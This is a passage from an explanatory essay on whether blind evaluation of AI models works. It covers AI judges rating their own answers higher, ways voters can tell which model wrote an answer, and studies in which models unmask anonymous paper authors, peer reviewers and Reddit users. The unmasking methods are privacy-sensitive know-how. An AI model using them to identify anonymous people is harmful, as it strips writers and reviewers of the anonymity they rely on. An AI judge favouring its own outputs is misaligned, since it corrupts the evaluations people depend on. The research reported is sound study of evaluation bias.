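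Doctors had not finished checking the answers, so a particular model may have been right about its own answer and the others wrong. But the models can't all have been right. Impartial judges would give their own answers an average place of 4.5, the average of the eight places, while these judges gave theirs an average of 3.4.

For 200 of the questions, Ansari and colleagues also ran a version that showed which model had written each answer. The bias was +1.15 places with the names visible and +1.24 with them hidden, so hiding them didn't reduce the bias and may have slightly increased it.

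Style is the likely explanation, since the habits that make a model's answers recognisable may also influence what it rates highly. Earlier research that Ansari and colleagues cite found that AI judges tend to prefer text that is more predictable to them, as text resembling their own would be. A judge can have this preference without recognising the answer as its own.

In the formula w + r × d, such a preference is part of w, the win rate with perfect blinding. Hiding names can reduce r to zero but doesn't change w. A person who uses ChatGPT every day might likewise come to like how it explains things and vote for a letter it wrote to a landlord, without wondering which AI wrote it. Blinding wouldn't prevent that, although a leaderboard of people's preferences may be meant to count it.

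### Why AI judges can't stand in for voters

People and models don't respond to labels to the same degree, so researchers can't rely on AI judges alone to estimate people's bias, even though they can relabel text and retest a model as often as they like. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people chose AI-written stories 47.8% of the time with correct labels and 61.5% with swapped ones. For AI judges, the figures were 29.8% and 64.1%, a change two and a half times as large. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), labels swayed people more than models when they judged faulty arguments. *Label Effects* (2026) reports that both rely heavily on labels when judging whether to trust a text. A researcher would have to test people on the same task to know whether an AI judge's figure was too high or too low.

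AI judges also have a conflict of interest that human voters lack, because one of the answers may be their own. This may have affected even the landing-page experiment. On a five-point scale, its GPT-5 judge scored work made with GPT models 0.33 points higher than human raters did, and work made with Claude models 0.15 points higher. The difference between those two gaps could be due to chance.

Brand bias may also skew 1,000 votes from one model more than single votes from 1,000 people. People's opposing loyalties partly cancel out, but a model that marks down anything labelled "Gemini" may do so in nearly every vote.

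## How far the comparison with peer review holds

A conference reviewer who searches for a paper's title may find a copy with the authors' names on it. Searching usually won't help a visitor to Chatbot Arena who asks for a letter to a landlord, because the two letters they receive are untitled and have only just been written. The visitor may still be able to work out which company's AI wrote each letter in other ways.

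### Searching for an answer's exact words

The visitor could paste a sentence from one of the letters into a search engine. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar search on a large scale. The researchers gave 3,696 everyday prompts to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, and searched 10 terabytes of public web text for exact matches with the answers. Almost every answer shared a run of 30 characters with some web page, but only about 2.5% shared a run of 100 characters and about 0.01% a run of 1,000.

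A thirty-character match wouldn't identify a model, because it is only about as long as "I am writing to let you know that", which many people have typed. Longer matches wouldn't identify one either. The web text dated from March 2022 or earlier, before any of these models came out, so the long matches were mostly older writing that the models had memorised. Searching for such a passage would lead to its original writer, and several models may have learned from the same page.

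A grader can identify a model by searching for the exact text of its answer if someone has already published that answer along with the model's name. Developers publish such answers when they demonstrate a new model, and researchers have released collections of real conversations, such as WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. If the organisers of a blind test reused answers from these sources, a grader could look them up.

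Reusing only the prompts is much safer. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) points out that the same model may word its answer differently each time. A new answer therefore usually won't match the stored one. Even a matching phrase could mislead, since different models often use some identical phrases when answering the same open-ended question, as *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports.

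AI-written papers and proofs are another exception if the developer has announced them. They have a title and a company's name, so a reviewer could find them as easily as any preprint. An unannounced AI-written paper is harder to trace. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) gave models the titles and abstracts of published papers and had them write new papers from them. Outside the abstract, the papers by GPT models shared almost no 13-word sequences with the originals.

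The 36% and 42% of reviewers who said they had searched for a paper used a method that rarely works on a model's answer, so we can't use these figures to estimate how many voters identify a model.

### Asking the candidates again

Unlike a peer reviewer, who can't ask suspected authors to write the paper again, an evaluator can put the same prompt to several models and see which one gives the answer most similar to the one being judged.

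Evaluators can recognize a company's model from its answers only if the models' answers differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river. Comparisons to other things, such as a pickpocket (16.4%) or a glacier (2.9%), were much rarer, and many came from five models that tended to offer several metaphors at once.

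Suppose a voter uses this prompt and believes that the answer came from GPT, Claude or Gemini. The voter asks each of them 50 times. With invented numbers, GPT compares time to a river 42 times, Claude 38 times and Gemini 44 times. GPT compares it to a pickpocket once, Claude 6 times and Gemini twice. If the anonymous answer says "pickpocket", and the three models were equally likely to begin with, the probability that Claude wrote it is:

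6 / (1 + 6 + 2) = 67%

If the answer is "river", the probability that it came from GPT is 34%, from Claude 31% and from Gemini 35%, so the voter has learned almost nothing from 150 requests.

Several prompts together give much stronger evidence. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, asked 94 models to answer questions such as "Name a smell" in one word, and recorded how often each model gave each answer. New answers from an unidentified model then earn each candidate a score:

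score = sum of log[(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1 × V)]

Here n is how many times the candidate gave that answer before, N is how many times Parikh had asked it the question, and V is the number of different answers the models gave between them, plus one. The guess is the candidate with the highest score. Adding 0.1 lets an answer the candidate has never given before count against it without ruling it out.

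The method picked the right model 28% of the time with five answers, 78% with 20 and 92.5% with 40. Guessing would be right about 1% of the time. A visitor to Chatbot Arena can choose such questions, and the site's filter for company and model names wouldn't stop them because no names appear. A doctor grading a finished answer can only repeat the question it responds to, which may not distinguish models well.

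#### When re-asking misleads

Random variation is the most obvious problem. In the example, Claude's answer is "pickpocket" 12% of the time. A voter who asks Claude only ten times has a 28% chance of never seeing that answer, and might wrongly rule Claude out.

Models can also change between the blind test and the comparison. The name a programmer uses to request a model "can point to updated model versions over time", according to *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026). Parikh asked 14 models the same questions again up to three months later, and their most common answers matched the earlier ones on 89% of them. Gradual change therefore seems a small problem over a few months, but a major update could immediately make the comparison useless.

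Hidden instructions may differ too. When Parikh added "You are a helpful assistant" before the questions, accuracy fell by 6 to 9 percentage points, and giving the model a made-up persona lowered it by 9 to 16. An evaluator often can't tell what instructions a service has added. When Parikh sent a one-line question to Grok 4.7, it used 1,247 input tokens, compared with 12 for GPT-4o, which suggests that the developer or OpenRouter had added a long text before the question.

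The comparison model may not be the one the evaluator thinks it is. Parikh tested 96 services that claimed to offer particular open models, and 92 of them matched the claim. One that advertised Llama 4 Maverick was running Gemma 4. An evaluator who used that service would have compared the anonymous answer with a Google model while thinking it was Meta's.

#### Asking a chatbot who wrote it

Evaluators can now paste an answer into a chatbot instead of working out themselves which company's AI wrote it. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) showed five models stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models and asked who had written them. The five had no web access, list of candidates or sample texts. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right developer for 99.8% of the texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

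Asking a chatbot which company's AI wrote a text takes a few seconds, so it is the closest thing a voter has to a reviewer's search for a paper's title. The voter would have to choose the right chatbot, though, since GPT-6.1 Sol was right about only 59% of the same texts. Desai and colleagues also didn't test letters, which are shorter and more formulaic than stories.

For the other eight developers, Fable 5.2 was right only 35% of the time. It and the two next-best models attributed to Claude at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Desai and colleagues think this may be because those developers trained their models on Claude's output, as Anthropic has alleged. A voter who relied on the chatbot would judge a Chinese company's model by Anthropic's reputation.

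### Papers have fingerprints too

Reviewers at the three software conferences rarely named an author correctly, but this doesn't show that anonymous papers, unlike models' answers, have no recognisable style, because software has been able to recognise authors for years. In *Cracking Double-Blind Review*, Bauersfeld, Romero and colleagues (2022) trained a program on papers by 2,070 prolific authors, with an average of 99 papers each, and tested it on other papers by the same people.

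Like the classifiers for chatbots, the program scores every candidate based on the text and picks the one with the highest score. It also uses how often the references name frequently cited researchers. A guess counted as correct if it named any of the paper's authors.

The program identified the author correctly 73.4% of the time, while a random guess would have been right less than 0.1% of the time. Its accuracy was 70.0% using only the text and 54.3% using only the references. Authors tend to cite themselves, and when the researchers removed those citations, accuracy from the references alone fell to 43.3%. Leaving out self-citations would therefore give an author only limited protection from being identified.

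That program could name only people whose papers it had trained on. Desai and colleagues gave models 120 new papers on language processing, posted in October 2026, and no list of names. Claude Fable 5.2 named one of the authors for 46% of the papers. It did so for 72% of papers that cited their authors' own work and 42% of the rest.

#### Style or subject?

A model might guess an author from the subject alone, since only a few people may work on it. To measure this, Desai and colleagues took 34 papers and asked Claude Opus 5.5 to name two researchers who work on each paper's problem. It named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time when given five keywords, and 53% of the time when given the title and abstract. When given the full text and asked who wrote it, it was right 76% of the time.

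The full text evidently contains more clues than the subject, but a good description of the subject was enough for about half the papers. With only 34 papers and two different questions, these figures are a rough guide to how much the writing adds.

*Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* supports the same conclusion. An older model, Qwen2.5-72B, was given a paper's title and abstract and the names of five researchers, one of whom was an author. It picked the author 69% of the time when the other four came from unrelated fields, but 42% when they worked on similar topics. Twenty graduate researchers who did the harder version were right only 11% of the time, oddly below the 20% expected from guessing.

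Researchers choose what to write about, so a paper's subject can help a reviewer guess who wrote it. On Chatbot Arena, the visitor chooses the subject and both models receive the same request, so the visitor has to rely on how each model handled it.

This may also be why rewriting does little to disguise a paper. When Desai and colleagues had Gemini paraphrase the papers to hide the authors' style, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell only from 34.7% to 31.4%, but for a set of private peer reviews, it fell from about 41% to about 15%.

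#### Reviewers can be recognised as well

Peer reviews allow a stricter test, because models can't have seen the names behind them. One of the researchers, Hal Daumé III, had helped run ICML in 2020 and still had access to 15,136 unpublished anonymous reviews. Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55% of them.

Double-blind review also hides reviewers' names from authors. Fable 5.2 weakens that protection too, because an author could paste in a harsh review and ask who wrote it. The model's reported confidence is also a fairly good guide to whether it is right. On texts that people had published online, its answers were correct 87% of the time when it reported at least 25% confidence.

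### Candidates, past reading and pooled judgements

A voter on Chatbot Arena usually has only a few developers to consider, while a paper could be by any of thousands of researchers. Having fewer candidates makes identification easier, but by less than one might expect. In one of Bauersfeld's tests, where the program had only 25 papers by each author, its accuracy was 56.4% with 5,292 candidates and 62.5% with 226. Accuracy rose much more, to 81.6%, when the program had all the available papers by the same 226 people, about 213 each.

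A shorter list of candidates still helps. Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 ICML's published list of 3,672 reviewers, and the model's accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%. It could have scored at most 84%, because some reviewers had kept their names off the list.

Familiarity had an even larger effect on whether a model could identify users of the discussion site Reddit. Fable 5.2 named the author of 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year, but 2% of comments by people who hadn't posted there. Individual writers have noticed something similar. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper reports that Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words of an unpublished draft. It couldn't identify friends of hers who publish little under their own names, although it sometimes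 guessed other people in their circle. In *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens (2026) reports being identified despite being far less well known. These stories are weaker evidence than the Reddit figures, because someone whom Claude didn't recognise would have had less reason to write about it.

Models also get better at recognising other models when they have examples. Dietrich (2026), in *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 which of four models had written each political analysis. Claude was right 70% of the time with no examples and 99.6% of the time after seeing 40 labelled ones.

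Nobody has run this test on people, but an everyday user of ChatGPT has probably read far more of its writing than most reviewers have read by any one colleague. Recognising ChatGPT's style is also more useful, because it helps every time ChatGPT is being judged, whereas a reviewer sees a given colleague's work only occasionally.

The two settings also combine judgements differently. Suppose each evaluator has a 10% chance of recognising the source. If a paper has three reviewers, there is a 27% chance that at least one of them recognises an author, and that reviewer's bias can decide the outcome. Recognition therefore helps or harms some papers by luck and leaves most unaffected. On a leaderboard, a model with 10,000 votes will get close to 1,000 from people who recognise it. If recognition makes those voters 20 percentage points more likely to choose the model, it gains about 14 rating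 points against an equal opponent, which gives a popular developer a steady advantage.

### Differences of kind and of degree

| | Anonymous paper | Unlabelled model answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy online with a name on it | Common | Very rare | Kind |
| New text from the candidates on request | No | Yes | Kind |
| Who chose the subject | The author | Usually the evaluator or organiser | Kind |
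| Recognisable style | Yes | Yes | Degree |
| Plausible sources | Up to thousands of people | A few developers | Degree |
| Text by each that the evaluator has read | Often little | Often a lot | Degree |
| Judgements combined | A few | Often thousands | Degree |

Because peer review and leaderboards differ in kind, a remedy that works for one can fail for the other. Retitling submissions, as Rastogi and colleagues proposed, would not help a leaderboard, because there is normally no named copy of a response for evaluators to find. To hide which company's AI wrote a response, a leaderboard would have to disguise the writing itself.

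The difference in style may shrink as researchers let models write for them. Desai and colleagues ran 1,559 recently published peer reviews through Pangram, an AI-writing detector, which flagged 770 as AI-generated. Models could name the human reviewer for only 1% to 4% of those. A researcher who has Claude write a paper may hide their own style in the same way, but a reviewer could still recognise the subject and might recognise Claude's style.
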